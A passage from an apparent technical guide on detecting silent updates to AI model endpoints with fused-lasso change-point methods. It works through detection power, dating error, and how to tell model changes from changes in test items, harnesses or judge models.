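The value after day 3 has the largest absolute size only if *d* is greater than 2. If *d* were smaller, the fused lasso would have chosen another date or direction, and the analyst would not be running this test. The right comparison is therefore with drops of more than 2 points, not with all possible differences.

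If σ is 7 and nothing has changed, the difference between two three-day averages has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The probability of a drop of 10 points or more is 0.040, which is the ordinary one-sided *p*-value. The probability of a drop of more than 2 points is 0.363. The selective *p*-value is the probability of a drop of 10 or more given that the drop is more than 2, which is 0.040/0.363, or 0.11, so the drop no longer looks significant.

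The correction is much larger when a jump is barely large enough to appear under a high penalty. Suppose that at λ = 73.6 the running example has one jump, a drop at day 30. For the jump to appear there, the averages before and after the drop must differ by at least 4.9 points. If they differ by 5.5, the ordinary one-sided *p*-value is 0.001, but allowing for that minimum raises it to at least 0.35. A drop of 8 points could still give a selective *p*-value of about 0.001.

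This does not contradict the original alarm, because with a calibrated λ any jump is already evidence at the 5% level that something changed. The selective test requires further evidence about one particular date, after the alarm has already used some of the information in the scores. It is most useful when the fit has several jumps and the analyst wants to know which ones to believe.

The standard selective inference calculation assumes independent normal noise with a known σ. The analyst must also follow a selection rule that the calculation can represent, which rules out choosing λ by eye. Conditioning on everything that went into the selection can leave little evidence for the test, and *More powerful selective inference for the graph fused lasso* (2021) aims to reduce this problem.

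### Testing on fresh runs

A simpler remedy is to choose the date with one set of scores and test it with another. An ordinary test is then valid, because the noise in the second set did not influence the choice of date. The analyst has to fix the number of new runs in advance, rather than stop as soon as the result looks significant.

After a silent update, the old model may no longer be available, so new runs can measure the level after the suspected change but not the level before it. Comparing the new scores with the old ones that helped trigger the alarm reintroduces part of the selection bias. If the fused lasso reports a drop near day 30 when the model hasn't changed, the first 30 scores were probably high by chance. If the monitor then collects 20 new scores and compares them with those 30, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level will confirm the false alarm about one time in four.

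The monitor can avoid this by running the test twice a day from the start and leaving the second set of scores out of the fused lasso. If the first set points to a change at day 30, the second has 30 scores on each side. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 7 points, the difference between those two averages has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a real ten-point drop would stand out. This doubles the number of test runs, and anything that affects all of a day's runs, such as a shortage of computing capacity, would still appear in both sets. The monitor therefore also needs to run the test on later days and compare the new scores with the reserved scores from before the change.

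## How large and how long a change must be

Whether the fused lasso finds a change depends on the change's size, length and timing, and on how many answers the monitor collects each day. So anyone planning a monitor can work out in advance which updates it is likely to catch.

### A drop halfway through the record

The fit contains a jump whenever the largest absolute CUSUM exceeds λ, which is 73.6 in the running example. Suppose the true level drops by *H* points after day 30 of 60. The chance of finding the drop follows in four steps:

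1. On each of the first 30 days, the true level is *H*/2 above the overall average. These differences add up to 15*H*, the expected CUSUM at day 30.
2. The noise in the CUSUM at day 30 has a standard deviation of 7 × √(30 × 30/60), or 27.1.
3. For a 5-point drop, the expected CUSUM is 75, just above λ. The CUSUM at day 30 therefore exceeds λ about 52% of the time.
4. For an 80% chance, the expected CUSUM has to be 0.84 standard deviations above λ, at 73.6 + 0.84 × 27.1 = 96.4. Dividing by 15 gives a drop of 6.4 points.

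These figures slightly understate the chance of a jump because they are based only on day 30, while a CUSUM above λ on any day produces one. Counting every day raises the chance from 52% to about 65% for a 5-point drop, and from 80% to about 87% for a 6.4-point drop. A drop of 4.3 points then has a 50% chance of producing a jump, and a drop of just under 6 points has an 80% chance. The additional detections have the wrong date, but the error is usually small when the drop is in the middle of the record.

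The calculation also assumes independent noise with a known σ, so it underestimates the drop needed for detection if scores on neighbouring days are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 between successive days, λ has to rise to 90.2 and the CUSUM is noisier, so the drop needed for an 80% chance of detection grows from 6.4 to 7.9 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 11 points.

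### Smaller changes need more answers

For a drop in the middle of an *n*-day record, the same steps give a general formula for the size needed for 80% power:

*H* = 7.1σ/√*n*.

The monitor can therefore detect smaller drops by reducing the noise or by extending the record. If all the noise comes from the answers, σ shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per day, so detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many answers. The running example collects 50 answers a day. Detecting a 3-point drop takes 50 × (6.43/3)², or about 230 answers a day, which is between four and five runs of the 50-item test. A 2-point drop takes about 520 answers a day, or just over ten runs. If jumps on any day count, these requirements fall to about 190 and 430 answers a day.

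Running the evaluation once a day for longer works equally well in principle. Detecting a 3-point drop would take about 276 days of scores, half before the drop and half after, for the same total number of answers, but the provider may well change the model again in that time.

More answers help much less when some of the noise shifts all of a day's runs in the same direction. In the earlier example, 5.4 points of day-to-day noise would remain even with unlimited answers, so the smallest drop detectable with 80% power would be about 5 points. Whoever runs the monitor should therefore measure the day-to-day noise before paying for ten runs a day.

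| Size of change | Duration and position | Answers per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | last 30 of 60 days | 50 | found about half the time |
| 6.4 points | last 30 of 60 days | 50 | found about 80% of the time |
| 3 points | last 30 of 60 days | 230 | found about 80% of the time |
| 2 points | last 30 of 60 days | 520 | found about 80% of the time |
| 5 points | last 33 of 213 days | 50 | found about half the time |
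| 39 points | 4 days in the middle of 60 | 50 | missed, even without noise |

The chances in the table are for the CUSUM at the true date of the change, with λ set to give a 5% false-alarm rate at each noise level and record length.

### Recent changes

A monitor that has been running for months has a long record from before an update but only a few days from after it. Suppose it has 180 earlier scores when the level drops by 5 points. After another 33 days, the record is 213 days long and the expected CUSUM at the true date is

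5 × 180 × 33/213 = 139.4.

The penalty λ for a record of this length is 1.358 × 7 × √213 = 138.7, so the drop has only just reached an even chance of being detected. If a jump on any day counts as a detection, the drop reaches an even chance after about 26 days. But by then the CUSUM at the true date exceeds λ only a quarter of the time, so about half of these detections depend on the CUSUM exceeding λ at an earlier date.

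The long history slows detection because λ grows with the square root of the record's length. If the monitor fitted only the most recent 60 days, the CUSUM at the true date would reach even odds after 26 days instead of 33. But the odds would fall below even again after about 34 days, as scores from after the drop replaced those from before it.

A different remedy is to vary the penalty by date. Bleakley and Vert (2011), in *The group fused Lasso for multiple change-point detection*, multiply the penalty on a jump after day *k* by √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*), which makes jumps near the ends of the record cheaper than jumps in the middle. With these weights, the fit stays flat as long as

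|*C*_*k*| / √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*) ≤ λ for every *k*.

The left side is equally noisy at every date, so the method no longer favours the middle. For a record of about 200 days, a λ of about 3.16σ, or 22, keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%. The number of days until the CUSUM at the true date reaches even odds then falls sharply:

| Size of drop | Standard penalty, 180 earlier days | Standard penalty, latest 60 days only | Weighted penalty, 180 earlier days |
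|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 33 days | 26 days | 22 days |
| 10 points | 15 days | 9 days | 5 days |
| 20 points | 7 days | 4 days | 2 days |

The weights make changes in the middle slightly harder to detect. In the 60-day example, a drop at day 30 must be 5.4 points, rather than 4.9, to have an even chance of being detected. The weights also make the fit sensitive to a single bad score, since one result about 22 points below the average is enough to create a jump on the last day. They still seem worthwhile for a monitor meant mainly to detect recent updates, provided that its operator reruns the test before treating such a jump as an update.

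These delays are for a single fit. They will be longer for a monitor that refits every morning, because it needs a higher λ.

### Brief changes

The fused lasso is much worse at finding a temporary change. Suppose the score drops by *D* points for *d* days in the middle of the 60-day record and then recovers. The dip lowers the overall average by *Dd*/60, so each of the (60 − *d*)/2 days before it is above average by that amount. Without noise, the CUSUM just before the dip is therefore

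*Dd*(60 − *d*)/120.

For a four-day dip, about as long as one prompt change in Anthropic's Claude Code lasted, this is 1.87*D*. It exceeds 73.6 only if *D* is more than 39.4 points, so the pass rate would have to fall from 58% to below 19%. The formula for the fitted levels in *On change point detection using the fused lasso method* gives the same answer. The penalty raises a four-day dip by 2 × 73.6/4 = 36.8 points and lowers the 28-day stretches on either side by 2.6 points each, so it closes a gap of 39.4 points.

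The fit detects a dip only if its depth multiplied by its duration exceeds 2λ, or about 147 point-days. The threshold is somewhat higher when the dip takes up a large share of the record. A 10-day dip must be 17.7 points deep, and a 20-day dip 11 points. Noise can hide a deeper dip and occasionally lift a shallower one over the threshold.

A four-day drop is easier to find while it is still going on. If it covers the last four days of the record, it has only one jump, and without noise it appears in the fit once it exceeds 19.7 points. A 25-point drop would therefore appear on its fourth day. If the provider then restored the old model, a later 60-day fit with the drop in the middle would be flat. When the series is refitted daily, it is useful to save each day's fit, because a later one may no longer show a brief change that an earlier one found.

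Most of this difficulty comes from the penalty, not from a lack of evidence in the scores. If the four days to examine were known in advance, an ordinary test at the 5% level would have 80% power to detect a dip of only 10 points. Searching all possible dates raises the required dip, but not to 39 points. Penalizing the number of jumps instead of their size can make a much shallower dip detectable.

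### How close this comes to the limit

Statisticians have worked out how large a change has to be for any method to find it. Wang, Yu and Rinaldo (2018), in *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection*, consider a record with shifts of at least *H* points and stretches of at least *L* days. They prove that no method can reliably locate the changes in long records if

*H*²*L* < σ² ln *n*.

A shift half as large therefore has to last four times as long to be detected. The length of the record matters little, since ln *n* rises only from 4.1 for 60 days to 5.9 for a year.

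The formula describes how the requirement grows, but it is not an exact threshold for a short record. *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection* (2026) argues that the constant in front of ln *n* determines how hard detection is. Using 3 ln *n* where 2 ln *n* is correct amounts to treating a record of *n* days as one of *n*^1.5 days, so a 60-day record would be treated as one of about 465 days.

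A test that knows the date in advance gives a more concrete benchmark. Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization*, measure the strength of a single change after day *k* by its energy,

(*H*/σ) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*).

The energy of a change is the expected difference between the averages before and after it, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. When the date is known, a two-sided test at the 5% level reaches 80% power at an energy of 2.8. In the running example, this corresponds to a drop of 5.1 points halfway through. The fused lasso, which has to search all the dates, needs a drop of only about 6 points, so it has little room for improvement here.

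Even near the ends of the record, detection need not be much harder when the date of the change is unknown. Verzelen and colleagues prove that the energy needed to detect a single change anywhere in the record grows extremely slowly, like √(2 ln ln *n*). The fused lasso does not match this. For an even chance of detection at the true date, it needs an energy of 2.7 when the change is halfway through the record, but 6.2 when only the last 5% of the record comes after the change.

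The same arithmetic explains its trouble with short stretches. Under the general limit, *H*²*L* has to exceed a multiple of σ² ln *n*. In the fused lasso, *HL* has to exceed a multiple of λ, which is proportional to σ√*n*. Squaring this and dividing by *L* gives

*H*²*L* > a multiple of σ² × *n*/*L*.

If each stretch is a fixed share of the record, *n*/*L* is constant and the method does well. For a four-day stretch in a 60-day record, *n*/*L* is 15, and if the stretch stays four days long, the requirement grows in proportion to the length of the record.

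Published theory fits this pattern. Lin and colleagues show that when a record has a few long stretches, the fused lasso can find shifts almost as small as any method can. When a record has many short stretches, they report stronger guarantees for several other methods, including wild binary segmentation, which searches for changes in many randomly chosen parts of the record. The fused lasso's weaker guarantees may partly reflect their proof, which uses only the method's overall estimation error, but the four-day dip shows that the method does have trouble with short stretches.

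*Approximate l0-penalized estimation of piecewise-constant signals on graphs* (Fan and Guan, 2017) compares the total squared error in the levels fitted by the fused lasso and by a method that penalizes the number of jumps. With a fixed number of changes and *n* observations, the fused lasso's worst-case error grows at least as fast as √*n*/(ln *n*)⁵, while the other method's error is at most of the order of ln *n*. Because (ln *n*)⁵ is so large, the first expression overtakes the second only at around 10²⁰ observations, ignoring unknown constants, so for a score series the direct calculation for a short dip is better evidence against the fused lasso.

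### Dating a change

An analyst may be confident that the level moved but unsure when. Suppose the analyst dates a drop of *H* points *d* days too late. The fit then assigns *d* scores to the wrong level, which raises the sum of squared errors by *dH*² on average. Noise gives this increase a standard deviation of 2*H*σ√*d*. The average increase equals its standard deviation when *d* is 4σ²/*H*², or about 8 days for a 5-point drop. When the dating error is smaller than this, noise can easily make the wrong date fit better than the right one.

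Verzelen and colleagues prove that once a change is strong enough to detect, the error in its estimated date is of order σ²/*H*² days, and no method can achieve a smaller order. This error doesn't depend on the length of the record or the position of the change. Adding a year of earlier scores can therefore make a small drop easier to detect without making its date more precise.

*Exact asymptotic distribution of change-point mle for change in the mean* (Fotopoulos, Jandhyala and Khapalova, 2010) derives the distribution of the error in the maximum-likelihood date for long records with normal noise. Here, the maximum-likelihood date is the one that gives the smallest squared error. When the shift *H* is not much larger than the noise standard deviation σ, the estimated date is off by about 3σ²/*H*² on average. In the running example, this is about 6 days for a 5-point drop and 1.5 days for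 a 10-point drop. For the 5-point drop, half of the estimated dates would be within 3 days of the true one, but one in ten would be off by more than 15 days.

These errors matter when a monitor compares an estimated date with a provider's changelog. If the estimate for a 5-point drop is 20 July, a release on 8 July is still a plausible cause. Many providers release something in any given month, so a match within two weeks is weak evidence that a particular release caused the drop.

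More answers per day make the estimated date of a change more accurate because they reduce σ. With 230 answers a day, the average dating error for a 3-point drop is about 3.6 days, the same as for a 6.4-point drop with 50 answers a day.

The fused lasso's first jump is about as accurate as the maximum-likelihood date when the change is in the middle of the record, but it tends to be too early when the change is recent. In the example with 180 days before a 5-point drop and 33 after, the expected CUSUM falls by 4.2 points for each day later than the true date but by only 0.8 for each day earlier. Daily noise of 7 points can therefore move the maximum weeks too early. An analyst can correct for this by trying every date near the jump, averaging the scores on each side, and keeping the date with the smallest squared error.

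### Looking for one date in several metrics

A monitor may have several score series from one endpoint, such as results in mathematics, coding, science and law. If an update affects more than one of them, their combined evidence may reveal a change that is too small to find in any single series. Bleakley and Vert's group fused lasso looks for such shared dates. Write *y*_(*t*,*j*) for the score on metric *j* on day *t*, and μ_(*t*,*j*) for its fitted level. The method minimises

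½ Σ_*t* Σ_*j* (*y*_(*t*,*j*) − μ_(*t*,*j*))² + λ Σ_*t* √(Σ_*j* (μ_(*t*,*j*) − μ_(*t*−1,*j*))²).

The square root combines the jumps in all metrics on one day into a single length. Once one metric has jumped on a given day, a small jump in another adds little to that length, so the metrics tend to jump together. On most days, the penalty sets all the jumps to zero. The first shared jump appears where the sum of the squared CUSUMs is largest. Metrics in different units have to be divided by their noise levels first, or the metric with the largest numbers will dominate.

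Bleakley and Vert illustrate the benefit of joint fitting with three simulated series of 500 points that share five change points. Fitting each series separately led to errors, partly because two of the changes were very small in one series, but fitting them jointly recovered all five change points. Fotopoulos and colleagues found a similar benefit with a different method in records of water flow in the Nacetinsky creek in Germany from 1951 to 1990. The series for February, July and August showed no significant change when tested one at a time, but showed a significant increase when tested jointly.

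Whether pooling metrics helps a monitor depends on how an update affects them. The table gives the shift needed in each affected test for 80% power, using the CUSUM at the true date. It assumes four 50-item tests, each with independent noise of 7 points, and a change halfway through 60 days. The group penalty for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 102. The separate fits each use a λ of 86.4, higher than a single test would need, so that the four together have a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

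| What the update does | One fit to the average | Four separate fits | Group fused lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four scores fall equally | 3.2 points | 5.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Two rise and two fall equally | undetectable | 5.0 points | 3.8 points |
| One score falls | 12.9 points | 7.3 points | 7.7 points |

If all the scores move together, a plain average works best. The group fused lasso does almost as well and also finds changes that cancel in the average. But when an update affects only one test, the other three add only noise, and fitting each test separately works slightly better. The group method's disadvantage grows with the number of unaffected metrics.

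Metrics that an update does not affect can also distort its estimated date. In Bleakley and Vert's theory, the first jump depends on the squared shift averaged over all metrics, including unchanged ones. *On Detecting Multiple Simultaneous Change-points in High Dimensional Non-Stationary Time Series* (2026) uses a similar average in its conditions for finding several shared dates. Suppose many metrics each have noise of 7 points and an update arrives after day 50 of 60. The first jump is at day 50 if all the metrics shift by 5 points, but at about day 38 if only a quarter of them do. Adding more metrics in the same proportion does not correct this error. The date-dependent weights remove this bias when there are many metrics.

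The theory assumes that the noise in each metric is independent of the others. The noise in accuracy, refusals and format errors is correlated when they are measured on the same answers, and a shortage of computing capacity could lower every score for the same few days. The group penalty would then be too low. Shuffling whole days gives a better threshold because it keeps each day's scores together, which preserves the correlations between metrics.

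Bleakley and Vert designed the method for hundreds of series, and a monitor that stores every answer could treat each item as a separate series. Suppose a test has 50 items, with each answer scored 0 or 1, and an update raises the pass rate of five items by 50 percentage points and lowers that of another five by the same amount. The average score stays the same, but at day 30 of 60, these ten items add about 560 to the sum of squared CUSUMs. Noise in all 50 items adds at most about 190 on average, with a standard deviation of about 38, so the change would be obvious.

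Item-level pooling is poor at finding small, widespread changes. If scores on all 50 items dropped by 5 points, the pooled sum would rise by only about 28, which is less than one standard deviation when every item is as noisy as possible. A test on the average score would detect the same drop about half the time. A monitor can run both analyses on the same answers by splitting the allowed false-alarm rate between them.

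## Telling a model update from a change in the test

So far we have assumed that the test stays the same, in which case any lasting shift in the scores comes from the system behind the endpoint. But maintainers also replace test items, revise the software that runs them and switch to new grading models. Each of these changes can shift the scores overnight, and the fused lasso shows a jump whether the test or the system changed.

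### Why one score series cannot separate them

Split the true level on day *t* into two parts:

*y*_*t* = *a*_*t* + *b*_*t* + ε_*t*,

where *a*_*t* is the model's level and *b*_*t* is the test effect, the number of points by which the current state of the test raises or lowers the score. The fused lasso estimates only the sum, μ_*t* = *a*_*t* + *b*_*t*.

Suppose the true level falls from 58 to 48 after day 30. The model may have become 10 points worse, or the test may have become 10 points harder. The model may also have improved by 5 points while the test became 15 points harder. All three explanations predict the same scores on every day. More generally, adding any series of numbers to *a*_*t* and subtracting it from *b*_*t* leaves the scores unchanged. More answers per day would give stronger evidence that the level fell, but no evidence about why.

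*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In its statistical model, a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged. The paper removes this ambiguity by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. This is enough because many of the models took several of the same benchmarks. A monitor that runs one test on one endpoint has no such overlap, so the ambiguity returns on every date when the test might have changed.

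In a well-known example from school testing, the 1986 US National Assessment of Educational Progress seemed to show a substantial fall in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). Most members of an expert panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration, but one member, Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). A later analysis, reported by Education Week (1990), concluded that the assessors had probably caused the drop by asking the 1984 questions in a different context. It advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," which evidently applies to the context of the questions as well as their wording.

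### Replaced items, leaked answers and stale facts

Replacing test items can change a model's score substantially. In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had software developers screen out faulty tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, and released the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified. With the same supporting software, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one.

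Routine maintenance has smaller effects of the same kind. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, the maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because the latest models solved them every time. Removing such tasks lowers the average score of any model that always passes them. If the running example lost five items that the model always got right, its expected score would fall from 29/50 to 24/45, or from 58% to 53%.

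Leaked answers are a less obvious problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If a model has no web access, a leak can raise its score only when the provider deploys weights trained on the leaked material. The step in the score then marks a real update, though not necessarily a more capable model. If the system can search the web, its score can rise without an update once somebody posts the answers.

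The correct answers to questions about current facts change over time. If a question asks for the newest version of a programming language, a model with fixed weights keeps giving last year's answer, and its score falls when someone corrects the answer key. If nobody corrects the key, a system with web search gives the new answer and loses the point instead. Coding tasks can also break when they download software that has since changed. The monitor can avoid much of this by storing fixed copies of everything a task needs and cutting off network access.

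### A revised harness

Epoch AI, a research group, runs its own evaluations on 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The change log on its page, *SWE-bench Verified*, records a major revision on 12 February 2026. Epoch AI changed the harness (the software that gives a model prompts and tools and collects its answers), the environments in which the tasks run, and the limits on how much text a model can use. When it retested key models, their performance improved significantly. Anyone tracking one frozen model through Epoch AI's published results would have seen an upward step on that date. Epoch AI's graph now shows only results from the new version by default.

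METR, an independent evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take humans. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and switched from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect. Its estimate for one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR (2026) attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and random noise.

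To isolate the effect of the harness, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. Its estimate fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3 and from 9.2 to 6.0 for GPT-4o, but rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In paired tests of the task scores, only the declines of o3 and GPT-4o were statistically significant. So a new harness can lower one model's score without lowering another's. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* likewise reports that GPT-5.4 models did better in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, than in a harness with only a command line.

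Changing the final calculation can also change the results. In a later post, METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its statistical model cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. A monitor should therefore keep the raw answers and recompute the whole series whenever the calculation changes.

### A new judge model

Many evaluations use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's answers. If the monitor reaches its judge through an API, the judge can change without notice, just as the endpoint can. Evaluators also commonly replace judges on purpose. In one July 2026 update, Snorkel AI (2026) changed which tasks counted on a coding leaderboard and switched to a panel of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

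*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter, as a correction for version changes might assume. Successive versions of open-weight models from three families graded the same 348 machine-learning research proposals, so any difference in the scores came from the judge. The study reserved 48 proposals as anchors, some clean, some flawed and some ordinary, and checked the results on 220 or 300 others. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

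| Judge replacement | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the wider pool | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

If a test consists of 50 new answers a day, its daily average has a noise level of 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations. The Qwen shift of 0.33 standard deviations is 2.3 times as large, or about 16 points in the running example. The fused lasso would almost certainly detect it.

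The three replacements also differed in ways the averages don't show. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its comments were still specific to each proposal. The new Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. The effect of switching to this judge would therefore change if the monitored model's answers improved, so no single correction would work.

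Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grading calls on anchors before a new judge goes into use. It has three steps:

1. Check whether the new judge still tells proposals apart. If more than half of its scores are the same value, or it barely separates clean proposals from flawed ones, do not use it.
2. Check whether the ranking has changed by more than it does between two runs of one version. If so, regrade everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
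3. If the ranking is stable but more than 10% of proposals land on the other side of the pass mark, convert the scores from one judge's scale to the other's.

The audit's thresholds were set after some of the data had been seen, then applied unchanged to two pairs of API models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the larger of two DeepSeek models was 0.42 more lenient than the smaller. The audit recommended converting the scores in both cases.

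The size of the correction is the least reliable part of the audit for a monitor. When Zhang and Yang had the GPT models grade the wider pool, the shift was 0.73, not 0.45. Correcting by 0.45 would leave a false step of 0.28, twice the daily noise of a 50-answer average. The categories also overlap, since Qwen's change was mainly a shift in the average but also reordered the pool by more than repeated runs of either version did. The audit therefore works well for rejecting a bad judge but poorly for joining two parts of a score series. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that judge upgrades were not interchangeable across four other datasets. It is safest to run an open-weight judge on the monitor's own hardware and never update it.

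### How a steady slide produces a step

A test can also change gradually. If one item that the model used to pass goes stale every ten days, a 50-item test loses about 0.2 points a day. Treat this as a straight line with no noise. Over 60 days, the average of the first 30 scores is then six points above the average of the last 30, and the CUSUM at day 30 is

15 × 6 = 90.

This exceeds the λ of 73.6, so the fused lasso reports a change even though the scores contain no step. With daily noise of 7 points, the CUSUM at day 30 alone exceeds λ about 73% of the time.

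Without noise, the fit at λ = 73.6 is flat for 27 days, falls in seven steps on consecutive days, and is flat again for the last 27. The steps add up to only 1.1 points. With noise, they are likely to merge into one or two larger jumps. If the analyst then averages the scores separately on each side of a single jump at day 30, the gradual decline looks like an overnight drop of six points. Testing with fresh runs would not expose the mistake, because the later scores really are lower.

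In a longer record, a slower slide can produce a false step. A slide of *s* points a day produces a CUSUM of *sn*²/8, while λ grows only with √*n*. Over 60 days, a slide has to reach 0.16 points a day, or about ten points in total, to produce a false step in noiseless scores. Over a year, a slide of 0.011 points a day, or four points in total, is enough.

This problem also arises in climate research. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of the long temperature record for central England, warns that a method for detecting shifts in the average can mistake a long-term trend for a series of shifts. In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, Romano, Rigaill and Runge (2020) warn that such methods can also mistake fluctuations in the average between real changes for additional changes.

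The running sum of residuals can help distinguish a slide from a single drop. It stays at or near λ for days during a slide, but at a single real drop it reaches λ once and then moves away. *On change point detection using the fused lasso method* suggests looking for this pattern to identify false steps between two real ones, and the same check applies here. The analyst can also compare how well a straight line and a single step fit the scores. In the example, the line fits better than a step at day 30 by an average of 180 squared points, or 3.7σ². This is weak evidence, so 60 noisy scores will often fit either explanation.

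### Anchor items and stored answers

All the remedies depend on keeping something fixed while the rest changes. The first step is to log the version of every item, prompt, harness and judge. Terminal-Bench's version numbering is a convenient template. When the first number changes, for example because a prompt or time limit has changed, testers must run the tasks again. When the second changes, they only need to regrade existing answers. When the third changes, old results remain valid.

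Anchor items are items that the monitor keeps unchanged so that it can compare scores from different dates. The procedure is:

1. Choose the anchors before monitoring starts, with a mix of difficulty like that of the whole test, and keep them private.
2. Send them every day with the same prompt, settings and position in the test. The 1986 reading results show why the context matters.
3. Plot the anchor score and the score on the other items separately.
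4. When someone replaces other items, look for a shift in the anchors. If they stay level while the rest moves, the new items are the likely cause.

The anchor score is noisier because it uses fewer answers. With 20 anchors out of 50 items, its noise level is 11 points, and the size of the drop that the fused lasso finds 80% of the time rises from 6.4 to about 10 points. It is better to keep all 50 items fixed when possible.

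Anchor items can also leak or become outdated. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty of test items in English and other languages, using the most stable quarter of the items as anchors. After adjusting for any overall shift in the anchors, it tests every other item for a difference in difficulty and limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. A monitor could compare two periods in the same way. If a few items showed large changes, they would be worth checking for leaks or outdated answers, although a real update can also affect only some items.

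To detect a change of judge, the monitor needs fixed answers as well as fixed questions, because a new judge also grades the answers to the anchor questions. The monitor can store a set of old answers with their grades and have the current judge grade them again. The endpoint plays no part in this, so only a change in the judge or its instructions can cause a lasting shift in the grades.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a version with 200 stored, human-graded answers. The judge regraded one of them for every five new answers it graded, and a sequential test checked for changes in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones. In simulated monitoring of assistant answers, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 new answers. With only 50 stored answers and one regrade for every 20 new answers,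 it detected the change in four runs.

Storing too few answers can also cause a change in the judge to be mistaken for a change in the monitored system. Li made the judge artificially harsher in 120 runs. With the smaller set of stored answers, the method made this mistake in 98 runs, because the alarm on the ordinary scores went off long before the scores on the stored answers showed a change. It never made the mistake with the larger set. A daily monitor can avoid this error by regrading a large batch of stored answers before it attributes any alarm to the endpoint.

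### A reference model

A reference model has fixed weights and software and is scored on the same test as the monitored endpoint. If *r*_*t* is its score, the monitor analyses the difference *y*_*t* − *r*_*t*. A test change that shifts both scores equally cancels out.

1. Choose an open-weight model with a pass rate close to the endpoint's, and run it on hardware that the monitor controls.
2. Test both models every day with the same items, harness and judge.
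3. Estimate the noise level of the differences and set λ from it.
4. Run the fused lasso on the differences, and plot the two original series as well.

The monitor should not rent the reference model from a hosting company, because a rented model could also change silently. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found 37 changes on commercial endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models.

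Subtracting the reference score adds noise. If both scores have independent noise of 7 points, their difference has noise of 7√2, or 9.9 points. The penalty rises from 73.6 to 104, and the drop that the fused lasso finds 80% of the time rises from 6.4 to 9.1 points. Averaging repeated runs of the reference reduces the added noise. With four runs a day the detectable drop is 7.2 points, and with ten it is 6.7. The repeats add no API fees because the monitor runs the reference model itself.

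Subtracting the reference's score may not add noise if the test uses new items every day. In the earlier mixed-difficulty example, the score had 7.0 points of noise, and the choice of items alone produced 5.4. If the same items are hard for the reference, that part cancels, and the difference has 6.2 points of noise.

Cancellation also depends on the change in the test moving both models' scores by similar amounts. Suppose that new items lower the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 for both models. An endpoint with a pass rate of 58% drops by 12.4 points, but a reference with a pass rate of 90% drops by only 5.5. The difference between them falls by 6.9 points even though neither model changed, so the reference's pass rate should be close to the endpoint's. Harness changes are harder to cancel because they can affect some models and not others, as METR found. Other changes apply to only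 one provider. In February 2026, Epoch AI fixed an error in how it counted the reasoning text of Google's models, although it expected no effect on existing scores. If the fix had changed those scores, a reference from another company could not have cancelled the effect.

Researchers who study weather records often subtract the readings of nearby stations from those of the station under study, so that shared weather cancels and changes in equipment or location stand out. This let the method in *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) flag a shift of only 0.26 °C at Tuscaloosa, Alabama. The method found three of four documented changes, but it missed one in 1956 and reported an undocumented one in 1909. *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (2015) averages three neighbouring stations because a shift in any one of them can create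 a false shift in the difference. A monitor could likewise average several reference models, which would also reduce noise.

Together, these comparisons narrow down the cause of a shift:

| What changed | Fixed items at the endpoint | Reference model | Stored answers, regraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitored system | can shift | steady | steady |
| Some of the other items | steady | can shift on the new items | steady |
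| The harness | can shift | can shift | steady |
| The judge model | can shift | can shift | can shift |

### Running the old and new tests together

When a change to the test is planned, the monitor can measure its effect directly:

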